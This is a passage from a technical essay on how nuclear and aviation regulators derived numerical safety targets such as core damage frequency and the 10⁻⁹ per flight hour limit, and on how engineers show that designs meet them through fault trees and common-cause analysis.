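But an improvement that makes a plant safer can also make it fail a criterion based on a ratio. Suppose that a plant has a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year and a release frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, so the ratio is 0.1. The owner installs better pumps, which prevent half of the accidents in which the containment would have held. Core damage now occurs 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year and releases still occur 10⁻⁵ times, so the ratio rises to 0.18 and the plant no longer meets the criterion. The commissioners wanted the staff to use the figure as guidance and did not want it to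 discourage accident prevention, which seems right.

### Core damage stays below the goals

In 2000 the staff proposed making the 1986 sentence about preventing severe core damage a safety goal, alongside the goals for individuals and society, but the commissioners refused.

There was a reasonable case for the change. The 1986 statement noted that a severe core damage accident can force an evacuation, contaminate property and erode public confidence, even if it kills nobody. The realistic figures for Surry also show that the health objectives alone would allow core melts much more often than anybody would accept. The 10⁻⁴ target already functions as a goal, and promoting it would have made this explicit.

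The argument against ranking the prevention of core damage equally with the prevention of deaths is that core damage is not itself harm to the public. At Three Mile Island, the containment kept nearly all of the radioactive material in. Under an equal ranking, a plant could meet every limit on risk to people and still fail a goal. The refusal also had a practical benefit that became clear later, because a subsidiary figure is easier to drop than a goal when it does not fit a reactor.

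### Targets in other countries

Other regulators use similar numbers, but their intermediate events and their treatment of new plants differ.

| Country or body | Core damage, per reactor-year | Release or death, per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10⁻⁴ | Large early release: 10⁻⁵ |
| IAEA's safety advisory group (1999), existing plants | 10⁻⁴ | Large release that needs a prompt response off site: 10⁻⁵ |
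| Canada, new plants | 10⁻⁵ | More than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137: 10⁻⁶ |
| Finland, new plants | 10⁻⁵ | More than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137: 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| United Kingdom | None | Death of a person off site: 10⁻⁴ at most, with an objective of 10⁻⁶ |

The advisory group also set a stricter core-damage target of 10⁻⁵ for future plants, the figure that Canada and Finland use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept 10⁻⁴ for new designs as well, although it expects designers to do better.

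Canada and Finland define a large release by the same quantity of caesium as Japan, and so avoid the problem that the NRC staff could not solve in 1993. The Canadian regulator chose this quantity because a larger release might force people to leave their homes for a long time. Its target therefore reflects the loss of land, which the American health objectives omit.

British regulators directly set levels for the risk of death and for radiation doses, and leave the operator to work out what these imply for the plant. The operator has to carry the calculation through to its uncertain last stage, but nobody has to define core damage. The American, Canadian and Finnish core-damage figures are all powers of ten, as one would expect of numbers that regulators chose by judgement and checked afterwards.

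### Reactors without a core that melts

In a water-cooled reactor, core damage is a fairly distinct event. The water boils away, the metal tubes around the fuel overheat, and the fuel begins to melt. Other designs lack such an event. In some molten salt reactors, the fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid that circulates through the system, so it is molten in normal operation. High-temperature gas reactors hold their fuel in many small particles with ceramic coatings. More of these particles leak as the temperature rises, but there is no obvious point at which the core becomes damaged. In its response to comments on new licensing rules, the NRC (2026) accepted that "core damage" may have no meaningful definition for some reactor types, and gave molten salt reactors as an example.

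The factors of 3 in 100 and 4 in 1,000 come from the quantity, chemistry and timing of releases from a water-cooled plant. The staff wrote in 2007 that they could define surrogates for the existing fleet only because researchers had studied severe accidents in those reactors extensively and analysts had completed many risk assessments. A new reactor design has no such record, so its designer might define an equivalent of core damage and estimate its frequency, but would still not know what to multiply that frequency by.

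The designer can instead calculate the risk of death directly and compare it with the health objectives. This shows whether the plant as a whole meets them, but does little to help decide which pumps or valves need special care. Engineers use a frequency-consequence curve for that decision.

### Frequency-consequence curves

A frequency-consequence curve limits the radiation dose that people outside the plant may receive from an accident, according to how often analysts expect it. The limit is very low for frequent events and higher for rarer ones. The intermediate event is now a dose at a stated distance, which analysts can calculate for any kind of reactor.

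The NRC staff proposed such a curve in NUREG-1860, a study they presented as research and not as a staff position. They took the doses from existing regulations and based the frequencies on engineering judgement and guidance from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an expert body that recommends dose limits. They did not calculate the curve by dividing the health objectives, so it has mixed origins, like the older targets.

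The staff combined the curve with requirements for defence in depth that depend on the same frequencies:

| Category | Frequency per reactor-year | What must still work after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10⁻² or more | All barriers, and backup means of shutting down and cooling the reactor |
| Infrequent | 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ | At least one barrier, a core that can still be cooled, one means of shutdown and one of cooling |
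| Rare | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ | No fixed requirement |

To apply the scheme, the designer first chooses which systems to rely on for safety and assumes that every other system that could help will fail. Analysts then estimate the frequency of each accident sequence, including an upper estimate that has a 95 percent chance of being at or above the true frequency. They drop any sequence whose upper estimate is below 10⁻⁷ a year, group similar sequences, and compare the worst consequence in each group with the curve. If a group exceeds the curve, the designer can improve the plant or rely on more systems, each of which must then meet a reliability target.

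The staff tried a draft of the method on a licensed pressurised-water reactor. Six events exceeded the curve and two failed the defence-in-depth requirements, which the staff took as a sign that the method would make future reactors safer than present ones. That may be so, but they had used high dose estimates and assumed that the plant's normal water supply and one emergency cooling method were certain to fail, because owners do not usually classify these as safety systems. The trial also left out fires, floods, earthquakes and accidents during shutdown, which would have added events. It showed that engineers could carry out the method, but it was weaker evidence about the plant's safety.

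Designers of new reactors mostly work from the curve in the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2019 guide. Its target dose at the site boundary is 1 rem for an event expected once in 100 years, 25 rem for one expected once in 10,000 years, and 750 rem at a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Multiplying each frequency by its dose gives an average dose per year:

- 10⁻² × 1 = 0.01 rem
- 10⁻⁴ × 25 = 0.0025 rem
- 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 750 = 0.0004 rem

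The allowed average falls by a factor of more than twenty from the mild end of the curve to the severe end, so one severe accident counts as worse than many mild ones with the same total dose.

The curve limits each group of accidents separately, but not their sum. A dose of 750 rem would probably kill the person who received it, so a single group of accidents at that end of the curve could use up the whole early-death limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for somebody living at the boundary. Two such groups would exceed it. The guide therefore uses the curve to sort and rank accidents, and applies the health objectives to the total risk from all accidents to judge whether the plant as a whole is safe enough.

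For conventional reactors, the NRC has also proposed defining design-basis and beyond-design-basis events in its rules. An accompanying draft guide sets thresholds for sorting events into categories.

### Part 53

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any kind of reactor. The NRC published the resulting rules, Part 53 of its regulations, in March 2026 as *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*. They took effect on 29 April 2026, but applicants may still use the older rules.

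Part 53 contains no core damage frequency, release frequency or limit on deaths. For accidents beyond those that the plant's safety systems must be designed to handle, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires an applicant's analysis to include "comprehensive risk metrics that satisfy associated risk performance objectives". The metrics measure the total risk from the plant, and the objectives are the values that the metrics must meet. The applicant proposes both, but the NRC must find them acceptable, and they must provide "an appropriate level of safety".

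Part 53 does not require applicants to use the 1986 health objectives, or even the qualitative goals above them. The NRC says the health objectives are one acceptable choice. A water-cooled applicant could instead propose core damage frequency and large early release frequency. Industry groups and others told the agency that the commissioners had earlier ordered the staff to remove the health objectives from the rule.

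Commenters objected to the draft for different reasons. One wanted the health objectives written into the rule, to rank human health above efficiency. Another wanted the section deleted, and saw it as a "back-door" way of restoring the objectives. A third asked the NRC to exempt plants whose worst accident would give a dose of less than 1 rem at the site boundary. The most substantial complaint was that applicants could not realistically invent a new risk metric and get it approved within a single application, when the NRC had taken many years to settle its own. That commenter predicted that applicants would fall back on the health objectives. Another feared that such a subjective requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones.

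The agency kept the section's wording, replying that applicants could use the existing objectives and that no single requirement decides whether a plant is "safe enough". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), a paper from a group that promotes advanced reactors, similarly treats the metrics as contributing to a finding of adequate protection but not sufficient for one. The agency's reply addresses the worry about burden better than the one about comparability. If every applicant uses the health objectives, new reactors will share a standard with the old ones. If some propose their own measures, the NRC will have to judge case by case whether they represent the same level of safety, and the rule does not give it a number for making that comparison.

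One commenter pointed out that the word "performance" suggests something measurable, whereas risk is calculated. The NRC answered that an objective may rest on either measured or calculated outcomes. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the agency has also said that the objectives "do not constitute a real-time requirement". Core damage frequency has had much the same status since 1990.

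In August 2026 the NRC issued a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), on approaches its staff would accept, and took comments until 21 September. Until the guide is final, applicants who want to use something other than the health objectives have little guidance.

The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that officials also mentioned a changed proposal on health objectives when they announced the rule. The NRC's published responses to comments record no resulting change to the section on risk metrics.

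Another 2026 decision affects how the cancer objective relates to core damage frequency. A 2025 executive order had criticised the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reported in July that the NRC would keep its current model in a proposed rule, but remove the requirement to hold doses as low as reasonably achievable. If the agency had assumed that very small doses do no harm, the lower of the two Peach Bottom estimates would have applied. The limit on cancer deaths would have stayed at 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, but a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ would have been even further below the frequency that limit allows.

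## How aviation reached one in a billion per flight hour

A catastrophic failure condition is, by definition, one that kills people, so aircraft regulators did not need a figure like the one the NRC staff took from Surry. They did have to decide how many such conditions an airliner has.

### The official derivation

Section 25.1309 of both the US and European regulations covers airliner systems, such as hydraulics and electrical power. US and European regulators explain the one-in-a-billion figure with the same reasoning, which goes back to the British officials who certified Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. The FAA sets out this reasoning in an appendix to its 2024 circular.

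| Step | Probability per flight hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners had about one serious accident per million hours | 10⁻⁶ | Accident record, to a power of ten |
| About 10 percent of these came from the aircraft's systems | 10⁻⁷ | Rough estimate |
| In a new design, all system failures together should do no worse | 10⁻⁷, now as a limit | Policy choice |
| An airliner has 100 catastrophic failure conditions | | Assumption |
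| Each condition gets an equal share of the limit | 10⁻⁹ | Convention |

Only the accident rate and the 10 percent share come from data. The derivation contains no argument that the existing rate was acceptable and no comparison with other risks.

The regulators assumed a hundred catastrophic conditions so that each could have a fixed share of the total limit, which lets engineers check one system at a time. Without fixed shares, a manufacturer would have to estimate the probability of every catastrophic condition in every system and add them up before anyone could tell whether the aircraft passed. The FAA says the British found this "onerous and somewhat impractical". The European regulator, EASA, acknowledges in its guidance that the figure of a hundred was arbitrary.

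Suppose an aircraft has 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its limit. Its systems would cause 300 × 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, three times the intended total. Meeting that total would require a limit of about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each condition. The method does not call for this correction, because its purpose was to avoid having to add up the probabilities of all the conditions.

Because failure data are imprecise, the FAA may also accept a calculated value of up to 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as "on the order of" one in a billion. Three hundred conditions at that level would give a total of 9 × 10⁻⁷, nearly equal to the all-cause accident rate from which the derivation began.

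The number of conditions also depends on how analysts describe them. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, an article for the International Federation of Airworthiness, notes that few conditions are catastrophic at the whole-aircraft level. Unrecoverable loss of control is one. If a manufacturer treats it as a single condition, the combined probability of all the fault combinations that lead to it must stay within 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If the manufacturer lists loss of pitch, roll and yaw control separately, the three together may reach 3 × 10⁻⁹. The FAA expects manufacturers to discuss the list with it early, which limits this kind of splitting, but the list remains a matter of judgement.

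### Rival accounts of the origin

Early rules for aircraft systems did not use probabilities. According to *Is it Safe?* (Tye and Lloyd, 1981), regulators allowed for failures by requiring duplicate or standby systems "in a somewhat arbitrary fashion". Vincent traces the shift to probabilities back to automatic landing in the early 1960s. Automatic landing systems had so many connections that engineers could not easily judge whether they were safe, and the old detailed rules left designers little freedom.

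The Air Registration Board, which then published the British requirements, issued a paper on automatic landing in November 1961 and a proposed method for assessing systems in January 1969. The Concorde standard on system analysis followed in July 1969. These dates come from the references in Tait (1994), *Reliability, safety and civil aviation*.

According to the FAA, the Concorde standard limited the combined probability of catastrophic conditions to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour but set no limit for each condition. The limit of one in a billion for each condition came when the British extended the scheme to their general requirements. The FAA adopted that limit in a 1982 circular.

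The FAA's circulars of 1982 and 1988 gave two ambiguous sentences on numerical risk and no rationale, according to *Normalized Average Probability*, an essay on the mathematics website MathPages. A committee of regulators and manufacturers later drafted a fuller explanation, which the European regulator adopted long before the FAA published its own. In the meantime, engineers could supply their own explanations.

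Vincent starts from a higher accident rate, which he puts at roughly four per million hours worldwide in the 1970s. Ten percent of that is four per ten million, and he says regulators set the objective at one per ten million to improve on the record. In the official account a new aircraft only has to match the record, whereas in Vincent's its systems have to be four times safer. But figures from the 1970s cannot be the source of a limit in a 1969 standard, though they may have been used later to justify it. The two accident rates may also be closer than they look, because the British estimate was only "on the order of" one per million.

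The computer scientist John Rushby reached the same number without accident records. He imagined 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all. If ten subsystems each have ten potentially catastrophic failures, and nobody expects any of the 100 to happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, each failure has a 1 percent chance of occurring during those 33 years, so no particular one is expected, but the chance that at least one of the 100 occurs is about 63 percent.

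In August 2024, engineers on a system safety mailing list argued about the origin of the one-in-a-billion figure. Phil Koopman, a software safety specialist, supposed that somebody had done a rough calculation, multiplying daily flight hours by the number of aircraft of a popular type and by their lifetime. He thought the assumed number of conditions might have been ten. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, replied that the figure came from about three decades of post-war experience, quoting *Systematic Safety*, a 1982 book by Lloyd and Tye that the British Civil Aviation Authority published.

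Rushby cites the quoted passage, and his argument uses the same 100 aircraft and 3,000 hours a year. But Lloyd and Tye calculated in the opposite direction. They started from the requirement of 10⁻⁹, assumed as many as 100 conditions, and obtained a total of 10⁻⁷. They noted that the fleet would then have one catastrophe in "30 odd years", which they considered close to "virtually never". They used the fleet to illustrate what the limit would mean in service, while Rushby used it as a premise.

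The accident record is therefore the better-supported origin of the number. Koopman was right that engineers had done a calculation with a fleet's lifetime, but Lloyd and Tye used it to interpret the number rather than derive it. The evidence is not strong, though, because the FAA published its account 55 years after the Concorde standard, and Lloyd and Tye wrote theirs more than a decade after it.

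### The severity scale

Most failures are not catastrophic, and the rule allows milder ones to happen more often. The FAA uses five classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency in words | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable: may happen during the life of each aircraft | 10⁻³ |
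| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Remote: unlikely in any one aircraft, but several times across many | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, or a few people die or suffer serious injury | Extremely remote: a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ |

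Each step up in severity cuts the permitted probability by a factor of 100. The circular does not derive the milder limits separately. Until 2024 the US guidance had one band, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, for everything between minor and catastrophic. Europe already had the hazardous class, and the FAA added it to match.

The limit on how often a failure may occur depends on the severity class that the manufacturer chooses for it. Boeing, for instance, classed a malfunction of the 737 MAX's automatic trim system as less than catastrophic. The scale also treats two deaths and four hundred deaths alike. MathPages explains that this makes sense from a passenger's point of view because, if an accident kills everyone on board, deaths per passenger-mile equal accidents per aircraft-mile, whatever the number of seats. Airliners cruise at similar speeds, so a limit per hour is roughly equivalent to a limit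 per mile.

Like the NRC's health objectives, this is a limit on individual risk. If a full 400-seat aircraft and a full 50-seat aircraft both just meet it, the larger one will cause eight times as many expected deaths per hour.

### Average probability per flight hour

To compare a design with the scale, the manufacturer averages the probability of a failure condition over the flights in an aircraft's life, then divides by the length of a typical flight.

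Suppose an aircraft has two flight-control computers and crashes if both fail on the same flight. Each fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other, and the crew checks both before take-off. On a four-hour flight:

- probability that a given computer fails: 4 × 10⁻⁵
- probability that both fail: (4 × 10⁻⁵)² = 1.6 × 10⁻⁹
- average probability per flight hour: 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ / 4 = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰

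The design meets the limit, but on a twelve-hour flight the same computers would slightly exceed it, at 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, because there is more time for a second failure to follow the first.

Flight length can also have the opposite effect. MathPages considers a system that is dangerous only in the first half hour of a flight, when its catastrophic failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The probability of catastrophic failure is then 10⁻⁸ per flight. This averages to exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour on ten-hour flights but 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour on two-hour flights, because an aircraft making the shorter flights takes off five times as often for every hour flown.

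With the one-hour divisor that the FAA uses for such cases, both aircraft would score 10⁻⁸ and fail.

### No single failure

The rule bans designs in which a single failure would cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be. This principle is older than the numerical probability targets. *Planning for super safety*, a paper on fail-safe design, says that present levels of safety in air transport would be impossible without it.

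Duplication also makes the numerical target reachable. On a ten-hour flight, a single part whose failure would be catastrophic may fail at most once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. With two independent parts, both working at take-off, each may fail once in 100,000 hours. With three, each may fail about once in 4,600 hours, a rate that engineers can check from ordinary service records.

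The numerical limit and the single-failure rule exclude different designs. The rule forbids relying on a single part, even one that meets the limit by failing only once in ten billion hours. Two redundant parts that each fail once in 1,000 hours satisfy the rule, but their combined failure rate is far above the limit.

To guard against shared causes, the FAA counts multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. For example, the failures of two computers that share a power supply count as one if losing the supply stops both. Mistakes in design, software or maintenance can also disable both at once.

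A narrow exception covers failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree would not occur. A manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies. Separate rules apply to certain other failures, such as some brake failures and the disintegration of engine rotors.

### Hidden failures and the 2024 rule

The two-computer calculation assumed a check before every flight. But some failures trigger no warning, so a backup that hasn't been needed may stay broken for months. During that time, the aircraft has only one working safeguard, though the crew believes it has two.

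The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that revised section 25.1309, acknowledged that the existing regulations did not prevent approval of such designs. The agency said that accidents and incidents had occurred partly because standards for hidden failures were insufficient. The FAA's main criteria dated from 1970, when aircraft systems were far less interconnected, and different systems had different standards.

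An advisory group recommended common criteria in 2010, and Europe adopted them in January 2020. Almost all the organisations that commented on the FAA's proposal asked the agency to follow the European text more closely, and it largely did. The rule took effect on 26 September 2024.

Manufacturers must now eliminate significant hidden failures as far as practical and shorten the time for which the rest can persist. If two failures can together cause a catastrophe, and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight, the design must satisfy three numerical conditions:

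- The probability that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000.
- Once it is present, the probability of the remaining failure must be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.
- The catastrophic condition as a whole must still be extremely improbable, on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

The FAA gives an example in which the extra limits change the result. An active part fails once in ten million hours, so it fails on a 2.5-hour flight with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. A second part fails four times in a million hours, and its failure stays hidden until mechanics check it, which they do every 1,000 hours. The probability that it is broken can therefore reach 4 × 10⁻³. The probability that both parts have failed is then 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. This meets the overall limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but the design still breaks the rule, because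 the probability of the hidden failure is four times the 10⁻³ allowed.

The extra limits exist because an average over all flights can hide a few very dangerous ones. Suppose that on one flight in a million a part is broken without anyone on board knowing, and that the remaining part fails once in 1,000 hours. The average risk is 10⁻⁹ per hour, but on that one flight it is one in 1,000 per hour, a million times the nominal limit.

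A design at both extra limits still misses the one-in-a-billion target, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ is 10⁻⁸. If the hidden failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, the remaining part can fail no more than about once in a million flight hours.

The rule also requires the maintenance checks that the safety analysis depends on, which manufacturers had previously set as industry practice. It applies the same general criteria to engine installations and requires manufacturers to consider how a failed system could change the loads on the aircraft's structure.

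### Small aeroplanes

The FAA allows much higher probabilities of a catastrophic condition for small aeroplanes, which its 2011 guidance divides into four classes. The limit is 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for the lightest class, typically single-engine piston aeroplanes weighing up to 6,000 pounds. It falls to 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ for the middle two classes, and commuter aeroplanes have to meet the airliner figure of 10⁻⁹.

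The guidance uses the same method with different inputs. Light single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours when flying in poor visibility. System failures again caused about 10 percent of these accidents, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. Because these aeroplanes are simpler, the FAA assumed ten catastrophic conditions instead of a hundred and allowed each a probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour. This limit is a thousand times higher than the one for airliners because the accident rate was a hundred times higher and the FAA assumed a tenth as many conditions.

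The shorter list is a sound reason for a looser limit on each condition. The accident rate is a more doubtful one, because using it gives aircraft with a poor record a more lenient target. Light aeroplanes also carry few people, often the owner and friends, which helps to justify the looser limit. Another justification is that if a strict standard makes a new instrument too expensive, owners will keep flying without it, which may be more dangerous.

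The target also depends on how an aircraft is used. Vincent reported that EASA planned to apply 10⁻⁹ to small electric vertical-takeoff aircraft if they carry passengers over congested areas.

### How the nuclear approach differs

The NRC based its goal on the other risks that Americans face and allowed reactors to add 0.1 percent to them. Aviation regulators instead used aviation's own accident record and asked new designs not to make it worse. The NRC's method works even for an industry that has never had a fatal accident, whereas aviation's needs a history of accidents. Concorde had none, so the British had to use the record of other airliners.

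A passenger who flies 100 hours a year on aircraft whose systems just meet the total of 10⁻⁷ per hour bears a risk of 10⁻⁵ a year, twenty times the NRC's limit on early deaths. Part of the difference is defensible, since passengers choose to fly and benefit from it, while a plant's neighbours may not have chosen to have the plant nearby. But the aviation derivation does not include that argument or any other about how much risk is acceptable.

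Aviation regulators divided their overall target by an assumed hundred catastrophic conditions, and that assumption is the weak point of their method. It would be easier to repair than the weak point in the NRC staff's method, which divided by a conditional probability of death taken from one plant. Each aircraft manufacturer already has to list the catastrophic conditions of its design, so a regulator could replace the hundred with the actual count. It would first have to set a rule for how finely manufacturers may divide the list.

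The NRC's limit would loosen if Americans had more accidents, whereas aviation's would tighten as flying became safer. If airliners now had one serious accident per ten million hours, the original reasoning would give 10⁻¹⁰ for each condition, but regulators have not repeated the calculation. The FAA keeps the Concorde values because aircraft designed under the whole scheme, including the fail-safe rule, have proved acceptably safe in service. It says the values are not goals for the accident rate.

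### When traffic grows

A limit per flight hour lets accidents rise in step with traffic. Lloyd and Tye's 100 aircraft flew 300,000 hours a year and, at a total of 10⁻⁷ per hour, would average one system-caused catastrophe in about 33 years. Fleets are now much larger. Ladkin gives 1,115 Boeing 787s in service and more than 11,000 Boeing 737s delivered, though not all of those still fly. With the same total and the same 3,000 hours a year per aircraft, a fleet of 1,115 would average one catastrophe every three years, and a fleet of 10,000 would average three a year. Returning the larger fleet to one in 33 years would require a limit of 10⁻¹¹ per hour for each condition.

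The number used to interpret the rule also does not always match the rule's wording. A condition is "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to occur during the total life of all aircraft of the type. A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour meets that definition for 100 aircraft that each fly 100,000 hours, since the expected number of occurrences is 0.01. For 10,000 such aircraft, the expected number is one.

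The verbal definition is therefore stricter than the numerical limit for an aircraft type that sells well, but a manufacturer has to certify a design before it knows how many it will sell. The FAA partly covers this gap by not accepting the number alone if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

Far fewer than three 737s a year crash because of system failures, so real designs do far better than the worst case the target permits. Airline accident rates have fallen greatly since the 1970s, which is why accidents have not multiplied with traffic. The replacement of older aircraft with ones designed to meet the target may explain some of that fall, but the target stayed the same and did not require the rate to keep falling.

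The FAA describes its original objective as making sure that adding more safety-critical systems did not raise the probability of a catastrophic accident. That objective concerns the accident rate, and the limit has stayed at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour since the 1970s. To hold the number of accidents constant, a regulator would have to tighten the limit in proportion to the hours flown.

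## Showing that a design meets a target too small to test

An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails by running many pumps and counting the failures, but this doesn't work for events as rare as the ones these targets limit. If a system's true failure rate is r per hour, its chance of running for n hours without failing is e^(−rn), which drops to 5 percent when rn is about 3. A system with a rate above 3/n would have less than a 1-in-20 chance of running that long without a failure. So when a system has run for n hours without failing, statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on its rate.

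To demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in this way, a manufacturer needs three billion hours without a failure. A single unit running day and night would take about 340,000 years. Even 10,000 airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would take a century, and they would be carrying passengers during the test. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Reactors have a less extreme target, but there are far fewer of them. Demonstrating a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year takes 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 300 years for a fleet of 100 identical reactors. By 2012 all the world's power reactors had accumulated only about 15,000 reactor-years, and they were far from identical.

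### Measuring the parts

Engineers measure parts that fail often enough to count, then calculate how often the failures coincide. The NRC's *An Example Risk Calculation* applies this method to one possible accident at Surry. It is an appendix to the 1990 five-plant study that also supplied the Surry conditional probabilities of death.

The accident begins when the plant loses power from the grid. The reactor shuts down, but the fuel still gives off heat, and most of the pumps that could cool it need electricity. Surry has one diesel generator for each of its two reactors and a third that can serve either. Between 1980 and 1988, the plant recorded 484 attempts to start them and 19 failures. The analysts ignored eight failures because they happened during maintenance, which left a failure probability of about 0.022, or 1 in 45. Counting all 19 would have given a probability of 0.039. The chance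 of two diesels failing independently, which depends on the square of that probability, would then have been three times as high.

An event tree lays out what can happen after a disturbance, here the loss of grid power. It branches at each safeguard according to whether that safeguard works. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends with either a safe plant or core damage.

Analysts use a fault tree to calculate the probability that a safeguard fails. They start with the failure of the whole system and work down to the part failures that could cause it. Surry's auxiliary feedwater system, which removes heat after a shutdown, has two electric pumps and one that runs on steam. The system fails only if all three pumps fail, so analysts multiply the pumps' failure probabilities. The steam pump fails if it does not start, stops running, is out for maintenance, or runs out of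 water, so they add the probabilities of these events, which is accurate enough when they are small. In a blackout, they set the failure probability of both electric pumps to 1, because only the steam pump can still run.

In the most likely version of the accident, the diesel for the first reactor does not start. The second reactor's diesel starts, but the spare fails, so the first reactor has no power for its electric pumps. The steam pump takes over and draws from a 100,000-gallon tank. A relief valve on the steam side then sticks open, and the pump has to replace the escaping water so quickly that the tank empties in about an hour. The operators fail to open the manual valve that connects a 300,000-gallon backup tank. Nobody restores power in time, the remaining water boils away, and the fuel is uncovered.

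| Event | Value | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power fails | 0.0994 a year | Surry's history and data on 63 incidents |
| First reactor's diesel fails to start | 0.0133 | Surry's start records |
| Second reactor's diesel starts | 0.966 | Surry's start records |
| Spare diesel fails to start | 0.0133 | Surry's start records |
| Grid power stays off for an hour | 0.44 | Data on past recoveries |
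| Nobody repairs a diesel within an hour | 0.90 | General industry database |
| Reactor's own relief valves close properly | 0.973 | General industry database |
| Relief valve on the steam side sticks open | 0.0675 | General industry database |
| Operators fail to open the backup valve | 0.0762 | Standard method for estimating human error |
| All nine together | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ a year | Multiplication |

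The result is about one such accident in 30 million years. That is too rare to observe, but most of the nine numbers come from events that people have counted, such as grid failures and diesels failing to start. The human error figure is weaker because it comes from a general method for step-by-step tasks done under moderate stress with well-designed procedures, not from a count of crews who forgot this valve.

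The computer found 215 other combinations of failures that produce the same sequence, and all 216 together have a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of every sequence that damages the fuel.

### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has two channels, either of which can shut it down, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands:

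10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables the other channel too, such as a technician who sets both to the wrong value. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance that both channels fail becomes

0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² = 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 9 × 10⁻⁷, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵

This is fifty times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. A third identical channel would hardly help if the same cause disabled it too. The probability would stay at about 5 × 10⁻⁵, although a calculation that assumed independence would give 10⁻⁹. Making each channel ten times more reliable would lower the probability by a factor of ten, rather than the factor of a hundred expected under independence. The better remedy is to give the second channel a different design, manufacturer and maintenance staff, so that fewer causes can disable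 both.

The error from ignoring shared causes grows as parts become more reliable. Surry's diesels fail about once in 45 attempts. If 5 percent of those failures have a shared cause, the chance that two diesels fail together roughly triples. The two flight-control computers in the earlier aviation example each failed with probability 4 × 10⁻⁵ on a four-hour flight. With the same 5 percent share, the probability of losing both would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. That is 500 times the limit of 10⁻⁹, which the design seemed to meet when shared causes were ignored.

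A single plant cannot measure the share. If 5 percent of diesel failures at Surry had a shared cause, its 11 failures in nine years would include about half of one shared failure on average, so a record with none says very little. Analysts therefore combine data from many plants, which assumes that their equipment is alike. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report of questions and answers, consider that assumption approximately valid for components but not for whole plants. (For software, nobody has an accepted failure rate to start from.)

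Components can also share the same uncertainty. Suppose both diesels have the same failure probability, which analysts think is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03. The average chance that both fail is (0.0001 + 0.0009) / 2, or 0.0005, but squaring the average probability of 0.02 gives only 0.0004. The Surry analysts accounted for this by using the same value for both diesels in each calculation.

### How wide the uncertainty is

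The nine values in the table come from one of 200 calculations. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks*, the main report of the 1990 study, describes how analysts replaced the most uncertain inputs with ranges, drew sets of values from those ranges, and ran the whole model on each set. The calculation in the table gives a frequency of 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year for the group of fast blackout accidents that includes the one above. The average over all 200 is 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, ten times as high.

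Where data were lacking, the ranges came from expert judgement. Seven panels of three to ten specialists from industry, universities, the NRC and its contractors worked for one to four months. Analysts trained them to avoid overconfidence, using practice questions with known answers. Each expert then gave probabilities in private, so that colleagues could not sway them, and the analysts weighted all the experts equally. The NRC still acknowledged that the resulting distributions of core damage frequency and risk were subjective.

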